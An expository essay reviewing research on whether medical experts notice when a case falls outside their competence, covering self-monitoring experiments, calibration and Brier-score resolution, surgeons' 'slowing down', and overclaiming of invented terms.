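# Whether human experts recognize when they leave their competence

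## What it means to leave one's competence and how noticing is measured

An expert is a person whose judgments in some field are far more reliable than most people's. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, review research on activities as different as accounting, chess and fire-fighting, and report that superior performance in one domain carries over very little to others. Every expert therefore has a competence boundary, beyond which their judgments are no longer reliable. Psychologists and medical educators have long studied whether experts can tell when they have crossed it. This ability is a form of metacognition, which means judging one's own knowledge and thinking. It lets experts stop, look something up or pass the problem to someone else. Without it, they will go on answering, and others may well believe them because of a reputation they earned elsewhere.

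Much of the evidence comes from medicine. For example, a cardiologist who sees heart failure every week may not suspect that a patient's breathlessness, which heart failure can also cause, comes from a lung disease that someone else should treat. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003) studied a similar situation in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*. They gave four patient cases each to 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine, and analyzed what the physicians said as they reasoned. The physicians came up with more hypotheses from their own specialty than from outside it, and rated those hypotheses as more probable. In the paper's word, specialists "pull" cases toward their own field. This result doesn't show whether the physicians felt uneasy about their diagnoses, and on a real ward some of them might have phoned a colleague.

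The limits of a doctor's competence matter for patients even between neighboring branches of medicine. *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, cites evidence that specialists working outside their area diagnose less efficiently than generalists and give lower-quality care, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

### Hard cases, adjoining fields and remote fields

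An expert can be out of their depth in three different situations, and might notice one while missing another. The first is a hard case within their own field, such as a cardiologist seeing a heart rhythm that fits no textbook pattern. The cardiologist knows in detail what an ordinary case looks like, and so has something to compare the odd one with.

The breathless patient with lung disease has a problem outside the cardiologist's field but close to it. Cardiology and lung medicine share vocabulary, tests and many symptoms, so the cardiologist can mistake the case for a familiar one.

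A journalist might also ask the same cardiologist whether a climate model is sound. Climate science is remote from cardiology, and nothing in Larrick and Feiler's review suggests that a cardiologist would do better there than any other educated person. They give the example that skill at getting out of checkmate has no bearing on skill at detecting fraud. A remote question is presumably easier to recognize as unfamiliar, but the cardiologist also has fewer means of telling a good answer from a bad one.

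Experts can overestimate or underestimate how far their competence extends into an adjoining field. *Education Research: The Inappropriate Consult*, a study of neurology residents, suggests that as physicians subspecialize, they start to treat their own knowledge as common sense and lose touch with what is central to other fields. They may then wrongly class an unfamiliar case as obscure or beyond their scope. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for referrals that seem needless to the receiving specialist, but acknowledges that nobody had investigated it in medicine. If this is right, some physicians underestimate their competence and refer patients they could have treated. Counting referrals would therefore be a poor measure of noticing, since a physician who referred every unfamiliar patient would score well despite referring unnecessarily much of the time.

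Most research on whether experts know their limits tests them on hard problems within their own field, but people often cite it as if it also settled whether experts recognize their limits in a neighboring field. For example, a cardiologist may be rightly unsure about a difficult heart case, but that doesn't show whether she would recognize the limits of her knowledge about lungs.

### From a signal to an averted harm

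Noticing helps the patient only if four things happen: a signal arises that the case is unusual, the cardiologist believes it, the cardiologist acts on it, and the action averts the harm. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, use an older distinction from cognitive psychology that covers the first three steps. Monitoring is judging what one knows, and control is deciding, based on that judgment, whether to treat the patient, look something up, or refer. The signal and the belief in it belong to monitoring, and the action belongs to control. The fourth step, averting the harm, depends on much besides the expert's thinking.

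This process can fail at any step. If the lung disease looks enough like heart failure, no signal arises. If one does, the cardiologist may attribute it to tiredness or to ordinary variation among patients. Even a cardiologist who believes they have left their competence may not act on that belief. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people are generally more likely to consult outside help when they are less confident, but sometimes fail to seek it even when their confidence is low. One reason may be that asking takes time and a colleague or supervisor may think less of the person who asks. The studies they reviewed cover many kinds of help, and they call for research on the resources that physicians would really use.

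Even a physician who notices their limits and refers the patient may not spare them unnecessary treatment. IgG4-related disease is a rare inflammatory condition with symptoms that resemble those of cancer or autoimmune disorders. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, reports that many people with the disease see several specialists and undergo unnecessary surgery or treatment before anyone reaches the right diagnosis. Presumably, some of the physicians who referred them had correctly recognized that the case was beyond their competence.

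Conversely, a physician sometimes notices nothing and the patient comes to no harm. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that physicians often get no useful feedback on their errors, because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another center or dies. Outcomes are therefore a poor record of what physicians noticed and a poor way for them to learn.

In 1994 the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith devised a procedure, described by Fraundorf and colleagues, for testing whether people withhold answers they would get wrong. Participants first answer general-knowledge questions and may skip any of them. A wrong answer costs them money, but a skipped question does not. They then go through all the questions again and must answer each one. They are much more likely to get a question wrong on the second pass if they skipped it on the first. Without the second pass, researchers couldn't tell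 whether people had skipped questions they would have gotten wrong or ones they could have answered correctly. The questions were on topics such as which chemical process forms glucose in plant cells, so the result provides little direct evidence about specialists at the edge of their specialty. Participants also faced no penalty for withholding an answer, which is rarely true for a physician with a patient in the room. Fraundorf and colleagues propose running the same two passes with physicians.

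### What "overconfident" can mean

Some studies test self-assessment, a general rating of one's own ability in a field ("How good a physician am I?"). Others test self-monitoring, the judgment of whether one can handle the problem at hand. Fraundorf and colleagues report that, in reviews of the medical literature, physicians' self-assessments predict their measured performance only weakly to moderately. But a physician who misjudges their general ability may still notice that a particular case is unusual. In laboratory experiments by the medical-education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, college students predicted their own performance much more accurately on specific questions than overall. College students are not specialists, but the gap is reason enough to treat the two abilities separately. People reach the limits of their competence one case at a time, so poor self-assessment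 is weaker evidence that experts miss those limits than it first appears.

"Overconfidence" needs the same care. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found researchers using the word for three different things:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly. A student who thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too highly against others. A student who believes she came top of the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
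- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test it by asking for a range that should contain the true answer, such as the length of the Nile, with 90% certainty. People's ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

A person can be overconfident about their score on a test and underconfident about how they did compared with others, or the reverse. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but mistakenly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

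Sanchez and Dunning (2023), in *Are experts overconfident?*, applied these distinctions to research on experts across several disciplines. They found that "expert", like "overconfident", has several meanings. Some studies define experts by experience, others by scores on tests of knowledge, and others by job title or professional degree. Experts under all three definitions were overprecise, though Sanchez and Dunning think this is probably because nearly everyone is. Experts defined by experience or title typically overestimated how often they were right, while results for those defined by tested knowledge were mixed. The few studies of overplacement mostly defined expertise by knowledge, and in those the experts tended to place themselves too low. Economists sometimes infer overconfidence from unwise behavior and inaccurate predictions, and experts were overconfident by that standard too.

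A finding that "experts" are overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the study recruited people with long careers, high scores or impressive titles. None of the three forms of overconfidence directly shows whether experts notice the limits of their competence. A cardiologist, for example, can be overconfident about everything and still be much less confident about lungs than about hearts.

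In Moore and Healy's theory of why people misjudge themselves, a person goes into a test expecting a certain score and comes out with a gut feeling about their actual score. That feeling is right on average but noisy, so the sensible estimate lies between it and the expectation. Someone who expected five out of ten and got two will, on average, guess a number in between, which is an overestimate.

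Suppose an expert who is used to being right nine times in ten starts answering questions where their true rate is five in ten. By the same reasoning, the expert's estimate might settle at about seven in ten. The expert would be overconfident, but their confidence would have dropped by twenty percentage points, so they would have registered part of the change.

By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of studies of overestimation ask for confidence one question at a time. That method cannot separate overestimation (overrating one's performance) from overprecision (trusting one's knowledge too much), because someone who is too sure that an answer is right does both. Asking people to guess their total score reduces the problem, but it also discards the case-by-case judgments needed to study the boundary of competence.

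### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

The two properties of those judgments that matter most are calibration and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In Fraundorf and colleagues' example, a physician who estimates that 10% of their initial diagnoses are wrong is well calibrated if 10% of them are. Resolution is how well confidence separates the cases a person gets right from those they get wrong. A physician who feels surer about diabetes than about thyroid problems, and is better at diabetes, shows good resolution.

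Some researchers hold that physicians' particular problem is poor calibration, in the form of overconfidence. Eva and Regehr reply that physicians seldom need to know how often they are right overall, but often need to know which patient to slow down for. Eva and Regehr have the better case on the narrower question of noticing the limits of one's competence.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

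Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of answers, p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect and higher is worse. (Some writers, among them Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add up the gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the figures for a right-or-wrong question.) In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

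Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert groups answers by stated confidence. Group k contains nₖ answers, all with stated confidence Pₖ, and fₖ is the share of them that are right. The share right overall is f.

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − Pₖ)². Despite its name it measures miscalibration, so lower is better.
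- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − f)². It is zero when the answers given with high confidence are right no more often than the rest, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty = f × (1 − f). It depends only on how often the answers are right, and stated confidence does not affect it.

Suppose an expert answers 100 questions. Sixty are in the expert's field, and the expert gets 54 of them right, or 90%. Forty are outside it, and the expert gets 20 right, or 50%. Overall, 74 answers are right, so uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.192, whatever confidence the expert states. The table gives the results for four ways of stating confidence.

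| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% throughout | 0.026 | 0 | 0.218 |
| 74% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 90% inside, 50% outside | 0 | 0.038 | 0.154 |
| 99% inside, 80% outside | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

An expert who says 90% throughout is as confident outside the home field as inside it, and scores worst. An expert who says 74% throughout is perfectly calibrated, because 74% of the answers are right, but is equally sure about familiar and unfamiliar questions. Good average calibration is therefore no evidence that an expert noticed the boundary. Saying 90% inside the field and 50% outside it improves the score to 0.154, and all of the improvement over saying 74% throughout comes from resolution.

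The expert who says 99% and 80% is too sure both inside and outside the field, but clearly less sure outside it. That expert's total is still slightly worse than that of the perfectly calibrated expert who noticed nothing. Measuring noticing therefore requires looking at resolution separately, as Han and Dunning (2024) did when they compared experts with nonexperts in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*.

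Resolution can mislead too. The formula squares the differences, so it ignores their direction. An expert who had it backwards, saying 50% inside the field and 90% outside, would get the same 0.038, though the reliability term would reveal the mistake, at 0.16. An expert can also earn resolution entirely within the field, by telling easy heart cases from hard ones, while being as confident about lung cases as about heart cases.

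Resolution also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions lay outside the field, with the same success rates, the expert who says 90% inside and 50% outside would have a resolution of only 0.014, despite noticing the boundary as well as before. And if people use nearly as many confidence levels as there are questions, most groups contain a single answer, so chance differences between groups raise the resolution score even when people have no insight into their accuracy.

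The cleanest check, which is simpler than any of these scores, is to sort the questions into those inside and outside the field before anyone answers them, then compare confidence and accuracy between the two groups. The researcher has to know where the field's boundary is, and in ordinary practice patients' problems are seldom classified this way in advance.

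## The case that experts notice when a problem is unfamiliar

Much of the case that experts notice when a problem is unfamiliar rests on the work of medical education researchers Kevin Eva, Glenn Regehr and Carol-anne Moulton, who is also a surgeon at the University of Toronto. They accept that physicians are bad at rating their overall ability, but argue that physicians can still judge correctly whether to go ahead with a particular patient.

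### Poor self-ratings, better decisions

There is plenty of evidence against self-ratings. Eva, Cunnington and colleagues (2004), in *How Can I Know What I Don't Know?*, called the weak correlation between self-ratings and other measures of performance "ubiquitous". Regehr summarizes hundreds of articles in a set of lecture slides, *The real problem of self-assessment* (2021). He reports that self-ratings bear little or no relation to ratings by others, and that all but the very best performers tend to overrate themselves, with the bottom quarter doing so most.

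The medical profession largely regulates itself, and it expects practitioners to find the gaps in their own skills and fill them with further training. If physicians can't find those gaps, this arrangement looks unsafe.

Eva and Regehr (2011), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, reply that researchers had measured self-assessment but not self-monitoring, which they describe as a moment-by-moment awareness. A cardiologist's mistaken belief that she is among the best in the country harms nobody as long as she stops when an unfamiliar rhythm appears on the monitor.

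Experts may find it easier to judge their competence on a single case than to rate their general ability. To rate her general ability, the cardiologist has to recall a fair sample of past cases, including those whose outcome she never learned, and compare her record with what other cardiologists would have managed. To judge one case, she can go by whether a diagnosis comes to mind, how fast, and whether rival diagnoses come with it. These cues can mislead her. *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2026) draws on Koriat's work on memory to explain that people cannot observe the quality of their own thinking directly, so they infer it from cues, some informative and some misleading.

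### Answering or deferring

Eva and Regehr tested the distinction between self-assessment and self-monitoring with general-knowledge questions. Their two-pass procedure was much like Koriat and Goldsmith's, except that participants saw only the deferred questions on the second pass. They also timed each decision to answer or defer, and asked participants to estimate how many questions they would get right, or had got right, on the whole test. They could then compare this conventional self-assessment with the same people's self-monitoring on the same test, as measured by deferrals, hesitations and stated confidence.

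Eva and Regehr first reported experiments of this kind in 2007. Participants more often deferred questions that they later got wrong. When they chose to answer, they took longer to make that choice on questions they got wrong. But their estimates of their total scores correlated poorly with their actual scores. In two studies that Eva and Regehr reported in 2011, performance was strongly related to the choice to answer or defer, the time that choice took, and confidence in the answer, while self-assessments were again poor.

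Of these measures, deferral is better evidence of noticing than response time. A person who defers a question has registered a doubt, believed it and acted on it. Someone who hesitates for a few extra seconds and then answers wrongly may not have recognized the delay as a warning, so a slow response is at most evidence that there was a signal to notice.

The contrast between the two judgments may also come partly from the statistics used to measure them. Suppose Ann expects to get 30 questions right out of 60 and gets 40, while Ben expects 40 and gets 30. The person with the higher estimate has the lower score, so their self-assessments look useless. Yet Ann and Ben might each have deferred nearly every question they were going to miss. Correlating estimates with totals shows whether people can place themselves relative to one another, which depends on everyone using the scale in the same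 way. The answer-or-defer test compares the questions a person attempted with the ones the same person deferred, so a participant's general optimism matters much less. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that the mind has two separate faculties, a bad one for self-assessment and a good one for self-monitoring. But Eva and Regehr's practical point still holds, because a physician deciding whether to treat a patient doesn't need to know how she ranks among other physicians.

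These experiments with college students showed that people who assess themselves badly can still monitor themselves well. The experiments tested trivia, so they left open whether the same is true of medical knowledge.

### From trivia to medicine

In *Influences on medical students’ self‐regulated learning after test completion*, Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012) gave 67 medical students a computer-based multiple-choice test and told them to attempt only the questions they felt confident about. The students got 71% of the attempted questions right, compared with 40% of the deferred ones. Their average confidence was 70 for right answers and 46 for wrong ones.

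This wide gap shows that the students' caution was informative, but they were still wrong on 29% of the questions they chose to answer. At these success rates, a student who deferred a fifth of the questions would catch about a third of their errors, compared with a fifth if they deferred at random. A student who deferred half would catch about two thirds, compared with half at random. Students would still have to defer many questions to catch most of their mistakes, including plenty they could have answered correctly.

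The students then reviewed the test with the correct answers marked. They spent an average of 8.3 seconds on each question they had got wrong and 4.0 seconds on each they had got right. They paid particular attention when the result contradicted their decision, such as when they had confidently attempted a question and missed it. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a way for learners to discover the limits of their ability. This method depends on receiving the correct answer soon afterwards, which a practicing physician can't count on.

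Regehr and other researchers looked for the same signs in the records of 3,597 candidates who took an exam with serious consequences, Part I of the Medical Council of Canada's Qualifying Examination. Candidates are typically finishing medical school and want to enter supervised practice. The multiple-choice part has 196 questions with five options each, covering six areas, including surgery and psychiatry. Nobody had told the candidates to defer questions, but they could flag a question to return to later and could change their answers. The computer logged the flags, the changes and the time spent.

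| What candidates did | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Flagged the question | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Changed the answer | 8.4% | 24.0% |

The differences all run in the direction that Eva and Regehr would predict and are far too consistent to be chance, but they gave only weak warning of error. Candidates left 90% of their initially wrong answers unflagged and stuck with 76% of them. If we assume for illustration that 30% of first answers were wrong, a flagged answer would have had about a 42% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one about 29%. Some candidates surely had doubts that they didn't flag because time was limited, so the figures may understate how much they noticed. The figures are still a useful corrective to the Agrawal result, because here candidates had to decide for themselves when to express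 doubt.

The team also divided the candidates into high, borderline and low performers. Even the low performers spent longer on the questions they got wrong, flagged them more often and changed their answers to them more often. But these differences grew with ability, so the candidates with the most errors to catch were the least sensitive to them. The gap in response time between right and wrong answers was 2.17 standard deviations among high performers and 1.20 among low performers. For flagging, the figures were 0.84 and 0.45.

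The researchers thought this was more likely to be because strong candidates know more areas of medicine, and so more often have the knowledge they need to recognize a mistake, than because good self-monitoring makes people better doctors. Two other findings fit that explanation. The three measures hardly correlated with one another (0.04 to 0.21), so a candidate who slowed down on wrong answers was not much more likely than others to flag them. And according to Hautz and colleagues, there is evidence that the difficulty of a particular case is a better predictor of how well students monitor themselves than their overall proficiency is. If self-monitoring depends this much on the material, good monitoring in one field is weak evidence of good monitoring in another. The researchers also acknowledged that flagging and changing answers might reflect skill at taking tests, and said that applying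 the results to clinical practice would be speculative.

### Practical skills and qualified doctors

Hautz and colleagues studied a task closer to clinical work than choosing among exam answers. They followed 141 Swiss medical students who had taken a course in abdominal ultrasound, which requires producing an image as well as interpreting it. Each student examined organs at six test stations and, after each one, rated how confident they were of having done well, from 1 to 5. An expert scored the performance out of 50. Six months later, 127 of the students took the test again.

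The median score fell from 36.0 to 34.3, and median confidence fell from 3.0 to 2.8. The correlation between a student's average confidence and average score rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Hautz and colleagues conclude that self-monitoring improved. That may be so, but this correlation is between averages. It shows that the more confident students tended to be the better ones, and a student could contribute to it without knowing which of the six organs they had scanned badly. In their main statistical model, which used the ratings from individual stations, confidence also tracked performance, slightly more closely at the second test. But the students gave those ratings after finishing each scan, while a physician has to decide before or during a scan whether to call someone over.

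Men also reported more confidence than women in this study, although the two groups performed equally well. Two equally skilled students may therefore reach the same level of doubt at different points, which is a problem for rules such as "ask for help when your confidence falls below 3".

Earlier research was less encouraging. In a study by Pusic and colleagues, described by Hautz and colleagues, medical students classified 50 X-rays as normal or fractured and marked each answer "definitely" or "probably". At first, certainty was associated with correct answers. Two weeks later, the students were less accurate but just as certain, and the association had weakened. Hautz and colleagues suggest that confidence may fade more slowly than skill but fall to match it after some months. Three other studies found that the accuracy of self-monitoring stays fairly stable through medical school. The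 X-ray result still matters because the limits of a person's competence can change. A surgeon returning from a long absence may no longer be competent at operations that feel entirely familiar.

All of these people were still learning medicine. In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) had medical students and medical specialists diagnose three new cases and rate their own performance without being told the answers. The specialists were better calibrated than the students, and participants in both groups were better calibrated if they had earlier received performance standards, a simple form of feedback. This is encouraging, though better calibration does not by itself show that specialists are better at noticing unusual cases. The examination candidates were slower when they answered wrongly,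 and Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reported a similar pattern among physicians in 1989. The physicians took longer over skin diagnoses that they got wrong than over ones they got right. Experience evidently does not remove this signal, at least within the kind of work doctors are used to.

### Slowing down in the operating room

Moulton asked how experts monitor themselves when the work has to continue, as it does for a surgeon who can't defer a question until the end of an operation. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), which she wrote with Regehr and two other colleagues, proposes a model of expert judgment. Researchers had tended to study either the analytic reasoning that experts can do or the fast, nonanalytic recognition that they acquire with experience. The model emphasizes coordinating the two. In this account, experts handle most of the work automatically, which is efficient,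 and shift to effortful analysis when the situation calls for it, and judging when to shift is a critical part of expertise.

On this account, experts' automatic habits are not necessarily a danger, because they free up attention. An experienced surgeon who dissects routine tissue without deliberating can attend to whatever does not fit, while a trainee who must think about every movement has less attention to spare. If that is right, experts should be better placed than novices to notice the unusual.

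Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, looked for the shift among practicing surgeons. In this qualitative study, they interviewed 28 surgeons from various specialties at four academic medical centers, for about an hour each. They also observed five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, for 147 hours across 29 operations. They worked back and forth between the transcripts, field notes and themes, and collected material until they found nothing new.

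The surgeons described the shift, and the researchers saw it happen, in four forms. These ranged from the most disruptive, "stopping", in which the surgeon halted the procedure, to the least disruptive, "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon kept operating while attending to a minor event. An observer looking only for surgeons who put down their instruments would miss most of these forms.

Unusual or complicated circumstances prompted these surgeons to slow down and pay closer attention. A surgeon can foresee some of these circumstances. If a scan shows a tumor lying against a large vein, the surgeon knows before the first incision where to slow down. Others are unexpected, such as badly scarred tissue or bleeding where there should be none. Slowing down at a planned point is good surgery, but it may owe more to the scan and the preparation than to alertness during the operation. Unplanned slowing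 is therefore the relevant evidence on whether experts notice that a case has become unfamiliar.

Moulton and colleagues also found that surgeons sometimes stay in automatic mode when the situation calls for effort. They call this "drifting" and link it to surgical errors and near misses. Drifting and fine-tuning can look alike from outside because the surgeon keeps working smoothly in both, but the surgeon is paying attention only when fine-tuning. Moulton and colleagues therefore reject the idea that automatic behavior is always inattentive, though their findings show that it sometimes is.

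This is the most realistic evidence on the optimistic side because it concerns qualified experts doing their real jobs, with nobody prompting them to rate their confidence. However, it doesn't show how often surgeons slow down when they should. Measuring that would require a list of the moments that called for slowing down, drawn up without reference to what the surgeon did. Interviews are especially weak here because surgeons can only recount the drifting they later discovered, which leaves out problems they missed without consequence. The observers could catch some of those moments, but they watched only five surgeons.

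The surgeons were experienced specialists at academic centers, not a random sample of the profession, and they were describing a quality that surgeons admire. The model may also be circular. If knowing when to slow down is part of what makes someone an expert, then a surgeon who regularly fails to do it is not fully an expert, and "experts notice" becomes true by definition. Researchers can test the claim only if they first identify experts by some other standard, such as their results on ordinary operations, and then look at how they handle unusual ones.

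### How far beyond the home field this reaches

These studies all tested people on general knowledge, medicine they had studied, or operations within their own specialty. None tested specialists on problems from another specialty, such as cardiologists on lung disease. The Canadian examination came closest, because its questions covered six areas, but the students who took it had studied all six and had no specialty yet.

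This matters because the questions may be difficult in different ways. Someone who can't remember the capital of Mongolia usually draws a blank, which is easy to notice. But a cardiologist who sees a breathless patient with lung disease thinks at once of heart failure and a plan for treating it, so nothing seems to her to be missing. Participants in an answer-or-defer experiment must sometimes get questions like this, where a wrong answer comes readily, and these presumably make up many of the 29% of attempted questions that Agrawal's students got wrong. Participants can do well on average across a mixed set of questions and still do poorly on these.

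The experiments also make unfamiliar problems easier to notice than they are in practice. An instruction to answer only when confident prompts participants to check their confidence at every question. A physician in a clinic has no such prompt. She has to think of asking whether a case is within her competence, and on a busy day with a familiar-looking patient she may not. This objection does not apply to the operating-room study, but that study did not measure success rates.

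Regehr himself gives one of the best arguments for caution. His slides describe the ability to assess oneself as specific to each domain, better where a person excels and worse where the person is poor. People are therefore least likely to have self-awareness where they most need it. He explains the widespread faith in self-assessment partly by the ease of finding extreme examples. Almost anyone can say that they could never play professional football and conclude that they know their weaknesses. They are right about football, but recognizing such a remote weakness takes no insight. The slides set belief against reality in a grid, with football in the box for correctly recognized weaknesses and, at first, only question marks in the boxes for mistaken beliefs. People can't fill in those boxes about themselves because they don't know which of their beliefs are mistaken.

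Strictly speaking, this argument is about self-assessment, and Eva and Regehr could say that it doesn't apply to self-monitoring. I doubt that self-monitoring can be completely exempt.

Regehr explains poor self-assessment with an idea from the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, that judging a performance takes the same skills as performing well. This should apply to a single case as much as to a career. The Canadian results fit this explanation, since the weakest candidates were the worst at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. They could still do so to some degree, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument, but they had all been through medical school.

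A fairer test would give cardiologists a mix of unlabeled heart and lung cases, let them treat or defer each one, and then have them diagnose the deferred cases anyway. Cardiologists who can recognize their limits outside their field should defer many of the lung cases they would get wrong, including those that look like heart failure. If they can do this only within cardiology, they should defer the unusual heart rhythms but confidently treat lung disease as heart disease.

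## The case that expertise hides its own limits

The psychologists David Dunning and Stav Atir and the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne give reasons to think that cardiologists would do badly on such a test and confidently treat lung disease as heart disease. In their view, knowing a field makes people confident even about things beyond their knowledge.

On this view, the training that makes someone an expert also makes it harder for them to notice when they leave their competence. A cardiologist examining a breathless patient can't consult a list of everything she knows about lungs, so she relies on her impression of herself as someone who knows medicine. Her training gave her that impression, along with enough general medical knowledge to make a wrong diagnosis look reasonable. A plumber, who has neither, would say at once that he didn't know what was wrong with the patient.

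If that is right, it also weakens Eva and Regehr's defense of self-monitoring. When a physician's training makes wrong diagnoses come to mind as easily as right ones, the cues she uses to judge a single case will make her confident even when she is wrong.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

It is hard to catch people being wrong about their own knowledge, because someone who claims to know what an annuity is may well be right. Researchers can get around this problem by asking about invented terms, such as "annualized credit." Anyone who claims to know what one means is either mistaken or bluffing. Psychologists call such claims overclaiming.

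Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning used invented terms in five studies, published in 2015 as *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. The first two concerned personal finance. In one of them, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 specific terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and three were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more participants thought they knew about finance in general, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

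To check whether some people simply claim to know everything, the next study looked at several domains, including biology, literature and philosophy. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed specifically in biology, and the same was true of the other domains. According to *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015), the relationship held after the researchers controlled for participants' confidence in their general knowledge.

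Participants might also have been bluffing to look good. In the fourth study, the researchers warned one group of 49 people that some of the terms would be fake, which gave bluffers a reason to stop. Fradera reports that the warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term. But those who considered themselves knowledgeable were still more likely to claim familiarity with the fake terms "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". This suggests that they were honestly mistaken. It also suggests that telling experts to be careful may make them more cautious in general without correcting the error that comes from feeling like an expert.

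The fifth study tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable about geography than the other participants did, and were then more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The quiz is unlikely to have taught them anything about small towns in Oregon, so feeling more knowledgeable probably caused the overclaiming.

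The studies sorted people by how much they thought they knew, although Fradera's headline calls these overclaimers experts. The results are therefore direct evidence only about the feeling of expertise, which real experts presumably have.

The domain-by-domain result also limits what the studies can show about leaving one's field. People who considered themselves biology experts overclaimed about biology, but their excess confidence did not obviously spread to philosophy. To explain why a cardiologist would misjudge a lung case, we have to assume that she sees her field as wider than it is, perhaps as "medicine", which includes lungs. That seems plausible to me, but the 2015 studies didn't test it.

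It is also unclear how well overclaiming on a questionnaire predicts what people do. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, the researchers expected people who overclaimed to be more willing to take risks, but found no such relationship. Overclaiming correlated moderately with confidence, but the researchers concluded that the two might be different things. Someone who marks "pre-rated stocks" as familiar might still ask questions before buying any.

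### Real knowledge and the feeling of knowledge

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, separated what people know from what they think they know. They combined 17 of their own studies in a meta-analysis, compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. People overclaimed less when they knew more about a topic, but overclaimed more when they thought they knew more. Actual knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who saw themselves as experts, who were also the most prone to it.

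Learning a subject therefore does not, as a general rule, make people worse at recognizing their ignorance of it, which was the most pessimistic reading of the 2015 studies. However, Atir and colleagues call the protection that knowledge gives "modest", and in practice knowledge and the feeling of it tend to grow together, as they do in medical school. Whether a particular doctor overclaims more or less than a layperson depends on how far the doctor's feeling of knowledge exceeds their actual knowledge.

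Doctors do overclaim. Malina (2025), in *WSB’s Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports that about 39% of the physicians in one study claimed to know at least one nonexistent medical term. That figure depends heavily on how many fake terms each physician saw. If the terms were equally tempting, a 15% chance of claiming to know each one would produce about that figure with three terms, and a 5% chance would with ten. So the result shows that physicians aren't immune to overclaiming, but not that they usually fail to recognize an unknown term.

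Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, and that automatic judgments went with less false familiarity. Less knowledgeable people deliberated more, and may have talked themselves into finding the term familiar. This complicates the operating-room research, in which slowing down was the safeguard. A surgeon who slows down can look again at the tissue, but someone who stops to think about the word "meta-toxin" has only the word to examine, and can easily think of something it might mean.

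Beginners are a particular worry because an introductory class can lead them to claim knowledge they don't have. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students who had taken an introductory finance class with students in a control class. The finance students claimed more knowledge of bogus finance terms. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when the researchers used incentives. A class in psychology and law had the same effect, and its students still overclaimed more than the control group two years later.

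Students choose their classes, so these comparisons alone don't prove that the teaching was responsible. Atir and Dunning therefore randomly assigned people in two experiments to basic training on GPS or on an unrelated topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers accounted for their test performance.

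Atir and Dunning argue that an introductory course can lead students to mistake guesses for knowledge in two ways. It makes them feel more expert, and it gives them a rough outline of the subject into which they can fit a plausible but wrong interpretation of something new. Before the course, an unfamiliar GPS term would have meant nothing to them, but afterwards they could guess at its meaning.

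These results can be reconciled with the finding that knowledge protects against overclaiming. An introductory course may increase how much students think they know much more than it increases what they do know. In that case overclaiming will rise, even though knowledge by itself reduces it. Overclaiming might then fall again as people learn more, though the two sets of studies don't show how much more they would have to learn.

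Of all the overclaiming research, this comes closest to the problem of experts working in an adjoining field. Many cardiologists, though experienced in medicine, are something like beginners in lung disease. They were taught some of it years ago and know roughly how lungs work. By this reasoning, they could be less able to notice their ignorance than someone who had never studied lungs.

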